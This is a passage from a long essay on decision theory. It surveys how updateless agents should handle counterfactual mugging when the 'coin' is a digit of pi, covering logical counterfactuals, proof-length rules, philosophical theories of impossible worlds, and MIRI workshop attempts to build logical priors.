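You could instead set the odds using what you know when you hear the offer. This avoids appealing to the distant past, but it makes the answer depend on the order in which the predictor tells you things. You should pay if it explains the rules before revealing that the digit is even, but refuse if it reveals the digit first. Under this rule, you should also refuse to pay in the original coin game, where you first hear of the offer after the toss.

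Nesov proposed instead that you decide from a shared state of knowledge, which may never have existed. Every version of you in the game sets aside what the other versions don't know. Together they choose a strategy, and then each applies it using the knowledge it had set aside. With a coin, each version sets aside how the coin landed, and they agree to pay. With a digit of pi, every version can calculate the same answer, so they set nothing aside and you refuse to pay.

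That result assumes that only versions of you in consistent worlds take part. Nesov later considered including impossible versions, each convinced of its own mathematics. A version in the odd world would "know" that the digit is odd, so the two of you would no longer share knowledge of the digit, and you would pay. You would both still know that 1 + 1 = 2, which seems like the right place to stop unless a predictor uses 1 + 1 = 2 as its coin. In that case, the game involves a version of you who believes that 1 + 1 is something else, and Dai's question comes up again. The shared state is the least arbitrary of these proposals about time, but it needs a rule for which impossible versions count.

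Another participant suggested that a proper logical coin must be harder to work out than simple facts about the chooser. Someone deciding whether to commit would notice that 1 = 1 before they finished, so they would never have made a promise that depended on 1 = 1 being false. This rules out the most absurd cases without relying on any chooser's personal history. The boundary is not sharp, however, because the 10,000th digit of pi is hard for a person to work out but easy for a computer.

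The regress is much less of a problem for someone writing a successor program, who bets with the credences they have. It arises for a reasoner who already knows the answer and has to choose which earlier state of ignorance to take the odds from.

### The cost of learning and the cost of not learning

Soto argues that every mathematical fact presents the same trade-off. If your actions depend on the trillionth digit of pi, you can do better wherever the digit is useful. But the versions of you in the odd and even worlds may then act differently, and you lose the benefits of their cooperation.

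Suppose you will meet both the predictor and a quiz host who offers $10 for naming the digit's parity. Someone who never learns the digit guesses in the quiz and pays the predictor, for an expected $5 + $4,950 = $4,955. Someone who learns it and acts on it everywhere gets $10 from the quiz and nothing from the predictor. If you foresaw both meetings, you could avoid this trade-off by planning to use the digit in the quiz and ignore it with the predictor, for an expected $4,960. But Soto argues that you usually cannot foresee where knowledge will help you and where it will hurt.

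Learning everything first and then deciding what to use leaves the original problem in place, because a predictor can respond to how your decision depends on what you have learned. To remove that dependence, you have to settle how to use the information without looking at it.

In the comments on Soto's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to fear information, because it can learn whatever it likes and still react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and restated the trade-off as a choice about whether a future action should depend on a given fact. An updateless agent has to make that choice using its prior, and there is no rule for when agents with different priors should allow the dependence. Yudkowsky is right that updatelessness does not require ignorance, but Soto's version of the problem remains because an agent with a poor prior can still choose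 the wrong facts to ignore.

Soto thinks the problem matters more in bargaining than in games with digits of pi. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves they crash. If you would swerve on discovering that the other driver won't, a driver who can predict this has no reason to swerve. You might therefore commit to driving straight before working out what the other driver will do. The other driver has the same incentive, and if you both commit early, you crash. Working out how an opponent will reason is partly a calculation, so each driver is tempted to commit to a policy before doing the mathematics.

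One commenter on Soto's post proposed updating on computations but not on observations. You would then pay when a tossed coin lands tails and refuse when a digit of pi is even. You would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and an agent that expected many games with logical coins could still build another agent to play them. Soto replied, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, that the boundary between computation and observation is not sharp. Reading a digit off a calculator's screen, for instance, seems to be both. The commenter answered that the line could separate what an agent calculates internally from what it receives through an observation channel. That is clear enough to follow, but it means you would refuse after calculating the digit in your head and might pay after reading it on a screen. Soto also worried that agents who follow the rule could lose out to agents who do not. The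 commenter was willing to lose some potential value to avoid what they called the mess of being updateless about logic.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* presents a game in which a program earns less if it updates on a computation. The program can take $5 or $10, and it knows a bit that the predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the program receives a large reward provided the predictor expects it to take the $5 when the bit is 0. Suppose the reward is $1,000 and the two values are equally common. Taking the $5 when the bit is 0 gives up $5 in half the games and brings in $1,000 in the other half. But a program that already knows its bit is 0 and considers only the present game takes the $10.

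Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* tries to get round this by using the same logical inductor in two stages. The program runs the inductor briefly and uses those early prices to choose a policy for how to use the inductor's later, better prices. In the game with the bit, the early prices would not yet reflect the bit, so the program could choose to take the $5 when it is 0. Demski shows that this handles several problems that seem to need updateless reasoning, but doubts that it offers the insight a real solution would. Someone must also decide how much mathematics to forget, by choosing how many steps to run the inductor before it selects a policy. If it runs for too long, its prices will already reflect the digit, and if it stops too soon, they will depend on accidents such as the order of its list of traders.

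### A prior that can change

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory), argues for a compromise. In a repeated version of the problem, you pay the predictor $100, and it returns every week forever with the same offer, based on the same coin. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have given you $10,000 in every week for which it predicted you would pay. By the original prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless chooser pays forever. After a hundred weeks, you have spent $10,000 for the sake of a world that didn't happen. Demski expects readers to doubt this policy even more if the predictor uses a single binary digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin.

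Demski argues that decision problems implicitly assume a good prior. A real agent has to start with a broad prior to learn which problem it faces, and a broad prior includes some very odd possibilities. Demski's example is a world of lizards who greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the prior gives this world a probability of one half, an updateless agent on Earth may refuse every counterfactual mugging to gain rewards from lizards that don't exist, and no amount of evidence that it lives on Earth will change its policy.

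Demski describes a possible remedy, a condition called Eventual Learning. On day *t*, the agent chooses its policy using its fully updated beliefs from some earlier day, and that earlier day moves forward without limit as *t* grows. Suppose the lag is ten weeks. In the repeated game with one digit, you pay $1,000 in total over the first ten weeks. From the eleventh week, your ten-week-old beliefs include the digit, so you stop. At even odds beforehand, this policy is worth 0.5 × $100,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $49,500. But if the predictor uses a new digit each week, your old beliefs never include the current one, so you pay every time. Demski wants the agent to behave this way in both games.

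Under Eventual Learning, the stopping point moves, so you never have to forget that 1 + 1 = 2 if you learned it long enough ago. But the length of the lag is still a free choice, and a lag of zero is ordinary updating. Demski offers the condition to show what is wrong with never learning, and does not firmly endorse it. Cole Wyeth similarly argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that consistency, taken to an extreme, can conflict with learning.

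Demski also sketches a different approach, credited to Scott Garrabrant and a forum contributor called Diffractor, in which the possible worlds bargain over how much weight each should have. In a toy example you start with $500, the predictor will come five times, and you choose how often to pay so as to maximise the product of your final wealth in the two worlds:

| Payments | Wealth in the rewarded world | Wealth in the paying world | Product |
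|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best choice is to pay twice. This fits the feeling that paying once is reasonable and paying endlessly is not, but the result depends heavily on how much money you start with. If you start with $1,000 instead of $500, the same method has you pay all five times. Demski concedes a more basic difficulty: in the world where you pay, you get nothing from the bargain and so have no reason to enter it. He can only suppose that the deal is part of some larger one.

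The case for revising the prior itself comes from a dialogue in Demski's post. Suppose you want an AI to make updateless decisions using the human prior, but you have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster. You would want the AI to find out which candidate is right and use it, rather than give weight to both forever. Demski says that people are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse, and that we should update as we find out.

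If accuracy were the only standard for a prior, the digit's true parity would get a probability of 1, and there would be no reason to pay. Demski tentatively suggests another standard, under which a coin is fair if you can naturally see it as part of a sequence that comes out close to half and half, with no pattern you can exploit. This is close to the condition that Garrabrant and colleagues used in the Benford test. It lets a late digit of pi count as fair for someone who can't calculate it, but it doesn't support treating 1 + 1 = 2 as a fair coin. Once you can calculate the digit, though, you can exploit the sequence, so this standard alone doesn't give you a reason to keep paying.

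The earlier forum post *Open-minded updatelessness* proposed a narrower kind of revision, for agents that have failed to think of some relevant possibility. Such an agent should add the possibility to its prior and then reconsider its commitments. One of the people behind that proposal explained, in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, that philosophical reflection on how to set a prior could also justify a change. Learning that a digit is even involves neither a new possibility nor such reflection. You had thought of both parities from the start, so under the narrower proposal you would keep paying.

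### Agents that trust their successors

In the dialogue, an imaginary critic says that any agent that updates will want to rewrite itself to be updateless. Demski answers that nobody had proved that updateless agents wouldn't also want to rewrite themselves. Seven months later, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) supplied some proofs. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them.

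The simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that the world is fair, meaning that results depend only on what the agent outwardly does, not on why it does it. For any policy that includes self-rewriting, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, so the two are worth the same. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The predictor in counterfactual mugging is fair in this sense because it rewards anyone who would pay, whatever their reasons.

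Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because nothing in it resembles trust. One calculation fixes every choice in advance, whereas real agents have to do new thinking in new situations. They turn instead to an agent that chooses one action at a time, still using its original prior. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. In one of their examples, the agent chooses twice between a red and a green button, with its memory of the first choice erased. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it will press red too.

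To prove that this agent also doesn't want to rewrite itself, they have to rule out such failures and limit each rewrite to a single future choice. They also assume that the agent can estimate how good its best future choice will be without knowing what that choice is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and consider the assumption a weakness of the proof.

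These results support part of Slepnev's argument. An agent that updates on the digit would want to write a successor unlike itself, and under the stated assumptions an updateless agent would not. But in these theorems the agent evaluates everything by its own prior. An agent with the lizard world in its prior would endorse itself just as much, so self-endorsement cannot show that a prior deserves to be kept.

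Demski and colleagues call the prior of an agent that is uncertain about mathematics "terrible", because a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. They use a coin of unknown bias to explain what they would want instead. Every bias is equally likely, and the predictor lets you watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. If that toss lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor may give you $100.

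If, on tails, the predictor considers what you would have done after seeing the same practice tosses, you should use those tosses to estimate the probability of heads, and pay only if it is below 10/11. Nine practice heads in a row put you exactly at break-even, and after a tenth you should refuse. If the predictor instead considers what you would have done after every possible series of practice tosses, and rewards you in proportion to how often you would pay, you should ignore the tosses you saw and pay. The same updateless rule gives both answers, because it uses evidence only if the predictor holds that evidence fixed.

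Applied to mathematics, this suggests a partial answer to Dai's regress. A predictor that bases its decision on a late digit of pi would presumably still picture you knowing that 1 + 1 = 2, so you can rely on that fact without losing anything. You only have to disregard what differs between the two cases. Demski and colleagues hope for an agent that behaves as if it had updated whenever that helps, but they have no proof that one exists.

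One obstacle is defining a mathematical observation. An agent's mathematical knowledge includes both what it has seen and how far it has worked out the consequences, so Demski and colleagues treat its entire state of belief as the observation. But a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences at a time, and a sentence describing all those prices is too long to be priced itself. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished modification assigns prices to these longer sentences so that each day's change in belief counts as ordinary conditioning on the new prices. Demski and colleagues conjecture that, with some further conditions, this would lead to a more realistic theorem.

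*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends their work to agents that misjudge their future choices. If an agent's estimate is off by some amount, the agent can see at most that much advantage in rewriting itself. Over many rounds of learning, the average error shrinks to zero. The result still requires either an assumption about how the agent's choices in different situations are related or an agent that explores its options. Because it concerns averages over many rounds, it doesn't limit the error in a single game about a single digit, which nobody can replay with the other parity.

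In *Coherent Care*, Demski lists having to choose a prior as a drawback of updateless decision theory, including having to decide which mathematical truths to build into the prior. Causal and evidential decision theory avoid this because their advice depends only on the agent's current beliefs. Demski suggests making the prior part of the agent's changing state, alongside its current beliefs. The agent could then remember what it used to be ignorant of and still change its mind about how much that ignorance should count.

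## What would happen if the digit were different

The $4,950 figure for paying depends on the predictor following the same rules in a world where the 10,000th digit of pi is odd. But that world could differ from ours in other ways, and the predictor might not exist there.

In the forum post *the many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging*, Garrabrant works through the steps for the leading digit of 2<sup>65,536</sup>, which is 2. The predictor asks for $10 if the digit is even, and if it is odd, pays $9 to anyone who would have paid the $10. You know the digit is 2, so you first have to imagine it being odd and ask whether you would still be playing this game. Reading the predictor's source code does not settle this, because the code might be different if the digit were odd.

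If the game is the same in the odd world, the predictor there has to imagine the digit being even and work out what you would do. Garrabrant's solution assumes that this second change exactly reverses the one you imagined, so that the predictor examines the real world and your real choice. But the reversal isn't guaranteed. If you imagine changing a single digit and the predictor imagines changing the rules of multiplication, the predictor will examine a third world.

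A logical counterfactual is a statement about what would be true if a mathematical fact were different. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015) that decision theory needs such statements even when no logical coin is involved. A deterministic program in a deterministic world can do only one thing, so every alternative it evaluates is logically impossible.

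Some logical counterfactuals seem sensible. If P equalled NP (roughly, if every puzzle whose answers are quick to check were also quick to solve), the codes that protect the internet would fail. This would still seem right after someone proved that P and NP differ. But classical logic lets you derive anything from a false statement, including that the codes would be safe.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example of the harm this can do. A procedure chooses an action by searching for a proof that it leads to the best outcome. Their example applies it to a program that always chooses Low, when High yields 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. If the procedure examines Medium first, it finds a proof that choosing Medium yields 3, because "the program chooses Medium" is provably false and a false statement implies anything. It therefore recommends Medium instead of High.

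### Editing the program

Nesov's solution, in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, is to change the program and leave the mathematics alone. The example uses the 10,001st digit of pi, which is 5, so the predictor has to decide whether to pay you. Suppose your strategy is one line of code:

```
if Is_Odd(Pi(n)) then Give("$100")
```

Here `Pi(n)` calculates the *n*th digit. Run normally, the program finds an odd digit and gives $100, and a predictor that simply ran it would take you for a payer. But the predictor wants to know what you would do if the digit were even. It therefore deletes `Is_Odd(Pi(n))`, writes `false` in its place and runs the rest:

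```
if false then Give("$100")
```

This program gives nothing, so you receive nothing. A program that gave $100 without checking the digit would still do so after the edit, and you would receive the $10,000.

The edit involves no contradiction, because it produces an ordinary program that differs from yours and leaves pi's digits unchanged. The hard part is finding what to edit. A program that has observed a coin toss stores the result somewhere, and the predictor can change that entry, but a calculation of pi may be scattered through machine code that nobody can read. Nesov replies that the game itself refers to the digit, and that the predictor should change whatever in your program corresponds to that reference. His reply doesn't explain how the predictor would find it.

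Nesov also describes an edit in which the predictor changes the position instead of the answer, replacing *n* with 10,000, whose digit really is even. The two edits can give different results. Suppose a cautious program calculates the digit by two formulas and stops if they disagree. It stops if the predictor overwrites the result of one formula, but carries on if the predictor changes the position, because both formulas then return 8.

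In the discussion below the post, Dai asked whether Nesov would also pay if the outcome depended on whether 0 is even, and how the predictor would work out what you would do if 0 were odd. Dai then concluded that there is no objective answer even for pi. Your source code determines what you do, but what you would do if the 10,001st digit were even depends on how the predictor makes its edits. Anyone who knew the predictor's code, and wanted the reward enough, would rewrite their own program so that the predictor's edits resulted in an agent that pays. Dai inferred that agents facing such predictors would want to rewrite themselves, however they make decisions.

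Dai allowed that a different question has an objective answer, namely what you would do if you were *told* that the digit is even. The predictor can give your program that message and observe its response. For a coin this is all the game requires, because you learn about the coin only from a message. With a digit, you can check the message. If the digit is odd, a program that checks will discover that the predictor lied, and its reaction to the lie may have little to do with its policy on paying. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* called the game ill-defined for this reason. You also cannot verify that an odd digit is even unless your method of checking fails.

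Dai also suggested a reason to pay that requires you to doubt only your own calculation. Suppose you calculate that the digit is even, and the predictor asks for $100. Either the digit is even, or it is odd and you are a copy that the predictor edited to test you. You would get the same result in both cases, so your credence stays at one half. Paying costs $100 if you are the original and earns the original $10,000 if you are the copy, so the expected gain is again $4,950. The argument fails if you can repeat the calculation in a way that the edit does not affect, because you could tell from the second result whether you are the copy.

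### Choosing the consequence with the shorter proof

A rule proposed in the comments on Slepnev's post compares the lengths of proofs, so nobody has to find the digit inside a program. Suppose the millionth digit of pi is odd, and the predictor wants to know what follows from the false statement that it is even. Because that statement is false, both "if the digit is even, you pay" and "if the digit is even, you refuse" can be proved. The predictor finds the shortest proof of each and accepts the one whose proof is shorter.

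If a program pays whenever the predictor asks, a few lines of its code are enough to prove that it pays if the digit is even. Proving that it refuses if the digit is even requires calculating the digit, finding that it is odd, and using the contradiction. The first proof is far shorter, so the predictor treats the program as a payer. The rule also handles a program that calculates the digit and pays only if it is odd, because assuming that the digit is even gives a short proof that this program refuses. As long as the digit is hard to calculate, the rule cannot give both answers for the same program, because short proofs of both would combine into a short proof that the digit is not even.

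One reader asked what happens when a digit's value has a very short proof. The difference in proof length then disappears, and an agent could lose the reward just because that proof exists. The usual reply is that a proper logical coin must be harder to work out than simple facts about the chooser. This restricts the rule to facts that are hard to work out.

The shorter proof can give the wrong answer even when the other proof is enormously longer. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents Sam Eisenstat's example of a program with two options. Option 1 yields $10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and nothing otherwise. Option 2 yields $5. The program takes option 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that option 1 would yield $10. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the program finds no such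 proof and takes the $5.

Since Peano arithmetic is in fact consistent, the program would presumably have received $10 if it had taken option 1. But Peano arithmetic proves that it would have received nothing:

1. Suppose the program takes option 1 and receives something. Then Peano arithmetic is consistent.
2. The program takes option 1 only if there is a proof that option 1 yields $10, so there is such a proof.
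3. Peano arithmetic can verify that proof. It can therefore prove that the program takes option 1 and receives $10, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

Peano arithmetic has no proof that option 1 would have yielded $10, so the rule selects $0. Eisenstat traces the mistake to step 2, which is a valid inference, but one that runs backwards from an action to the search that caused it. In a causal model, you would cut the link between an action and its causes before working out what follows from the action. Eisenstat knew of no good equivalent for proofs.

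*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the rule by adding "Peano arithmetic is consistent" to the assumptions. The $10 then follows in a few steps, while the proof of $0 has to go through Gödel's theorem. Eisenstat found a counterexample to the repaired version too. The post also notes that the method gives clear answers only about falsehoods with long refutations. A mathematician can reason fairly confidently about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, because its proof is long. Yet before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in early set theory, mathematicians reasoned mostly sensibly from its axioms, although the contradiction takes only a few lines to derive. They could do this because they hadn't noticed the contradiction, and proof length doesn't measure whether anyone has noticed one.

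*Counterfactual Induction* builds proof lengths into a version of logical induction, partly because conditional prices are unreliable for statements that are almost certainly false. The resulting values cannot always be probabilities. In one example, exactly one of four events must happen, and every group of one, two or three events has a value of about 1/2. The probabilities of the four groups of three would have to add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of the groups, but their values add up to only 2. If a market set its prices by a probability distribution, someone could sell a share in each group for a total of $3 and owe $2. Such values might show which consequences of an odd digit are more natural, but you could not simply use them as weights in an expected value.

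### Knowing that the digit is hard

The shorter-proof rule works only for hard facts, and a reasoner may be unable to prove that a fact is hard. Slepnev ran into this problem in the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, after writing the game as two short programs. The coin is a mathematical statement that takes a long proof to settle. The chooser uses only short proofs, while the predictor uses medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the chooser completely. If the coin is true, a chooser who pays loses $100. If it is false, the chooser gets $10,000, provided the predictor has a medium-length proof that "if the coin is true, the chooser pays".

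The chooser looks for short proofs of the form "if I do this, I get *Y* if the coin is true and *Z* if it is false", and takes the action with the highest *Y* + *Z*. For paying, it finds *Y* = −100 and *Z* = 10,000, a total of 9,900. Refusing could do better only if the predictor had a medium proof that the coin's truth implies payment. Combined with the medium proof that the chooser refuses, this would give a medium proof that the coin is false. The set-up rules out such a proof, so the chooser pays.

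Slepnev was not satisfied, because the person describing the game knows that the coin is hard but the chooser does not. The chooser cannot rule out that the coin has a medium-length refutation. If it does, the predictor could derive anything from the coin's truth, including that the chooser pays, and would reward refusers too. The chooser therefore cannot prove that refusing earns nothing. It pays only because it can work out the result of paying but not of refusing. Slepnev concluded that an agent too weak to settle the coin is certainly too weak to prove that the coin is hard.

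Demski replied that an agent could estimate the difficulty, from experience or from the assumptions on which cryptographers rely. In Nesov's game a rough estimate is enough. Let *e* be your credence that the coin is easy enough for the predictor to reward everyone, and suppose this does not depend on how the coin falls. The average advantage of paying is then

0.5 × (1 − *e*) × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100,

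which is positive until *e* reaches 99%. Slepnev's problem is therefore serious for an agent that acts only on proofs, but much less so for one with reasonable credences about difficulty. Slepnev accepted that logical induction might supply such credences.

### How far a false fact spreads

A mathematical fact is easier to imagine being false if it has few connections with the rest of what you know. Nesov ranked some cases by how connected they are. You learn how a coin landed from a single observation, so a predictor imagining the other outcome knows exactly what to change. A late digit of pi is a little harder, but it is independent of most of your knowledge and starts to affect your thinking only when you consider the question. Nesov expected imagining that 1 is even to be difficult and unintuitive, because it affects far more of what you know, but regarded the difference as one of degree.

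3<sup>1,000,000</sup> begins with 1. The power before it begins with 5.99, and three times 5.99 is 17.97, so for the millionth power to begin with 2, either every earlier power would have to be different too or ordinary multiplication would have to fail. One could also imagine log 3 being larger by about 0.00000005, but that would change the leading digits of many larger powers as well. The first digit of 3↑↑↑3 is also connected to other mathematical facts, but nobody can trace those connections, so a false value is no harder to imagine than the true one.

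It is unclear what it would mean for a simple arithmetic fact to be different. A reader asked Nesov what 13 × 3 would be if 3 × 3 were 8, and Nesov answered, "Which 3*3?" Someone doing long multiplication would say 38, but a computer multiplying in binary never looks up 3 × 3, so changing that entry in the multiplication table would not affect it. Before anyone can change the fact, they have to locate it in a particular system. Facts such as 2 + 2 = 4 are in so many places that changing every instance would leave little of the person whose choice the predictor wants to know.

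A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* considered a predictor that asks for $1 and says it would have paid $100 if the second prime number were 4. They at first wanted to treat this like any other counterfactual mugging, but decided that you probably shouldn't pay unless the predictor's simulation involves very drastic editing of your mind. On this view, the main difficulty is understanding a predictor that can evaluate such cases, and designing the agent is secondary.

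### Paying only when the world is unreal

Entanglement can also help the player. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a 2018 forum post, considers a kind of logical inductor that can already predict a distant binary digit correctly. The predictor pays $2 if the digit is 1 and asks for $1 if it is 0. If the digit is 1, the inductor adopts the policy of paying when asked. This brings in $2 and has almost no expected cost, because the inductor assigns very little probability to being asked. If the digit is 0, the inductor refuses to pay. It would therefore pay only in a world that is not real. If the two digits are equally common, it averages about $1 a game, compared with $0.50 for a player who always pays.

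This works only if the inductor in the predictor's imagined world can still work out the real digit. Its calculation there need not give the false digit, because an inductor contains every fast trading program, and some of these calculate the digit by obscure methods, in encrypted form, or with constant checks for errors. To make all of them get the false digit, the predictor would have to falsify everything connected with the digit, then everything connected with that, until it had falsified all of mathematics. The post concludes that there is no clean answer to what such a reasoner would do if the digit were different.

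The predictor could edit only the most obvious calculations. Suppose the digit is really 1, and the predictor tests two inductors by making their obvious calculations return 0. The first relies mainly on hidden calculations, so it still believes that the digit is 1 and pays. The second relies on the obvious ones, so it believes that the digit is 0 and refuses. Without the edits, both would correctly believe that the digit is 1, but only the first gets the reward because they reach that belief in different ways. Demski and colleagues' proofs about self-rewriting assumed a fair world, where results depend only on outward behaviour, so they do not cover this predictor.

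You do better by using any evidence that the predictor holds fixed, as in Demski and colleagues' example of the practice tosses. Suppose a clue agrees with the digit 75% of the time, and the predictor keeps the clue the same when imagining the other digit. Agreeing to pay only when the clue points to a 1 raises your average from $0.50 to $0.625.

According to the post, these problems have more to do with influencing the predictor's calculation than with caring about impossible worlds. That explanation fits a reasoner who has many hidden ways to find the digit. A reasoner with only one calculator, which the predictor can imagine showing a different digit, cannot influence the calculation that way and still has to decide whether to pay.

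### Selling a decision that ignores the digit

While criticising a proposal for insurance between civilizations, Soares described the game as a sale in which the predictor offers to pay you for a decision that is logically independent of the digit. On this account, you may calculate the digit as long as you do not base your decision on it. You should accept if the payment is worth more than the information would be, and you should make that comparison without using the digit.

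In Nesov's game, acting on the digit would save you $100 whenever it is even, worth $50 on average. The predictor offers $10,000 whenever it is odd, worth $5,000 on average. The difference is $4,950, as before. The predictor also has to check that your decision is independent of the digit. If the predictor is naive, Soares says, your best response is to calculate the digit and pay only when you are in the unreal world.

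Soares's account also explains why entanglement matters. You can usually ignore a late digit of pi, provided the predictor did not choose it to its own advantage. If the fact is 2 + 2 = 4, you cannot compare $5,000 with $50 without relying on arithmetic, so you have no independent way to judge the price, and Soares would probably reject the offer.

Soares leaves open how to tell which logical facts a decision is independent of. Two predictors could disagree about that, just as they could disagree about which edits to make, the question Dai raises. The account also needs a prior, since the calculations of both $50 and $5,000 treat the digit as equally likely to be odd or even.

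### Impossible worlds in philosophy

Philosophers usually evaluate a statement of the form "if this were so, that would be so" by considering the possible worlds most like ours in which the first part is true. The statement is true if the second part holds in all of them. In the standard theories of David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, it is also true if there are no such worlds. If the digit is in fact even, there is no possible world in which it is odd, so these theories make both "if the digit were odd, the predictor would pay" and "if the digit were odd, the predictor would not pay" true.

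Williamson's *Counterpossibles* defends this result and argues that some such statements seem false because people rely on a fallible rule of thumb. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) defends the common-sense view that some are true and others false. Someone deciding whether to pay needs this kind of distinction, because on Williamson's view every policy would have every result in the odd world.

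*Impossible Worlds* (Nolan 1997) extends the standard method to counterfactuals with impossible premises. For every statement that cannot be true, Nolan accepts an impossible world in which it is true, and ranks these worlds by their similarity to ours in relevant respects. For example, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes tried to square the circle, which is impossible. It seems true that if he had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, but it seems false that every statement would then have been true. On Nolan's account, a world that differs from ours in a little geometry is much closer to ours than the "explosion world", where every statement is true.

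Nolan thinks that people can reason about impossible worlds. For example, if proving that pi is rational would have made you rich, you can infer that you would have owned more than five dollars, because the impossibility is mostly confined to mathematics and doesn't change the facts of finance. But the inference is not logically valid, because the consequences of what is true in an impossible world may not be true there. Nolan believes that almost no general principles hold for every impossible assumption.

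For the logical coin, this approach suggests that in the nearest world with an odd digit, the predictor has made the same offer and keeps its word. This rules out worlds where the predictor vanishes or pays everyone, but it doesn't settle what your calculator shows. If the calculator shows an odd digit, you cannot tell from inside that the world is impossible. If it still shows an 8, you can tell, and you could choose to pay only in the impossible world. Nolan's method requires a judgment about which of these worlds is more similar to ours, and two predictors might judge differently.

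Philosophers also disagree about how much logic impossible worlds obey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* gives one definition of them as ways things could not have been, and another as worlds where the laws of logic fail. *In Between Impossible Worlds* (2024) says that one family of theories requires them to obey some non-classical logic, while another allows worlds that obey no logic at all. Consequences are easier to trace in a world that obeys some logic. But if that world also kept the axioms of arithmetic, the digit might be both even and odd, and the predictor would both ask for money and pay it.

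The philosopher Graham Priest argues that everything holds in some world. Soto, in *On the use of impossible worlds*, explains the argument with intuitionist logic, which rejects the law that every statement is either true or not true. Even if this logic is mistaken, it seems right to say that if it were correct, the law would fail, and wrong to say that the ban on contradictions would fail too. To distinguish these claims, Priest needs worlds where intuitionist logic is correct. Soto agrees, but asks why there should not also be a world where intuitionist logic is correct and the law still holds. Soto concludes that no fixed formal system can cover all impossible worlds, since people can always imagine the system itself being different. If that is right, any prior over impossible worlds must leave some out.

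These theories do not determine how much weight an odd world should get. Nolan's ranking orders worlds by their closeness to the actual world but does not assign them numbers. The actual world is at least as close to itself as any other world is, so if the digit is even, the ranking favours even worlds, though it would favour odd ones if judged from an odd world.

Garrabrant makes a similar point about the leading digit of 2<sup>65,536</sup>. Whether the digit is even or odd is already settled within each world, so you can't use either world to decide how much weight each should get. You have to imagine not knowing the digit and estimate the probability that it is even. Benford's law gives 39.11% for an even digit and 60.89% for an odd one, so agreeing to pay $10 is worth about $1.57 on average, whereas at equal odds it would lose an average of 50 cents.

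A reader of the post suggested asking how the predictor chose its number. If it might have used a digit of pi instead of a tower of exponents, your weights should reflect both possibilities. If you think the two are equally likely, the weight on "even" rises to about 44.6%, and the policy of paying is worth about 53 cents.

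## Attempts to construct a prior that includes impossible worlds

To play counterfactual mugging using a fixed logical prior, an agent must assign numerical weights to both parities of a digit that nobody has calculated. These weights must be computable and must stay the same when somebody proves what the digit is. Under the ordinary probability axioms, the false parity gets no weight. A logical inductor gives it some weight at first, but removes that weight as its traders work out the digit.

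Slepnev took this problem to a September 2013 workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describe three attempts to solve it, mostly by Slepnev and Christiano. They wanted a program that inherits its odds from a creator who could not calculate the digit. The program should pay the predictor but still calculate the digit when offered an ordinary bet.

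### Adding axioms at random

Christiano and Fallenstein already had a way to spread probability over all consistent theories. You start with an empty theory and go through every possible axiom in turn. If the theory already proves or refutes the axiom, you leave the theory unchanged. Otherwise you add either the axiom or its negation at random. Every consistent theory with finitely many axioms then has some chance of appearing, but no theory combines the axioms of arithmetic with a false claim about a digit of pi.

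The workshop relaxed the test to allow theories that give a digit the wrong value, rejecting a theory only if it had a short proof of a contradiction. Arithmetic plus "the digit is odd" passes this test, even if the digit is even, when calculating the digit takes long enough.

The process can get stuck. Suppose "short" means at most 1,000 lines, and your theory leads to a contradiction in 600 lines if you add some axiom and in 650 lines if you add its negation. Joining the two proofs shows that the theory was already inconsistent, but the joint proof has about 1,250 lines, so the theory had passed the test. Now you can add neither the axiom nor its negation. The participants considered going back to adjust the earlier probabilities, but they saw no way to guarantee that a statement's probability would converge, and they gave up the idea.

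Even a version that never got stuck would not have been calibrated in general. If it reached "the first digit of 3↑↑↑3 is a 1" before any related statement and decided its truth with a fair coin flip, it would give the statement a probability of one half instead of the 0.301 given by Benford's law.

### Scoring theories by the checks they pass

The workshop next tried giving each theory a "quality" score between 0 and 1. Here a theory labels every sentence true or false, and the labels may contradict each other. A theory's quality is the probability that it passes a randomly chosen consistency check. Only consistent theories score 1. The quality of a single statement is the highest quality of any theory that labels it true.

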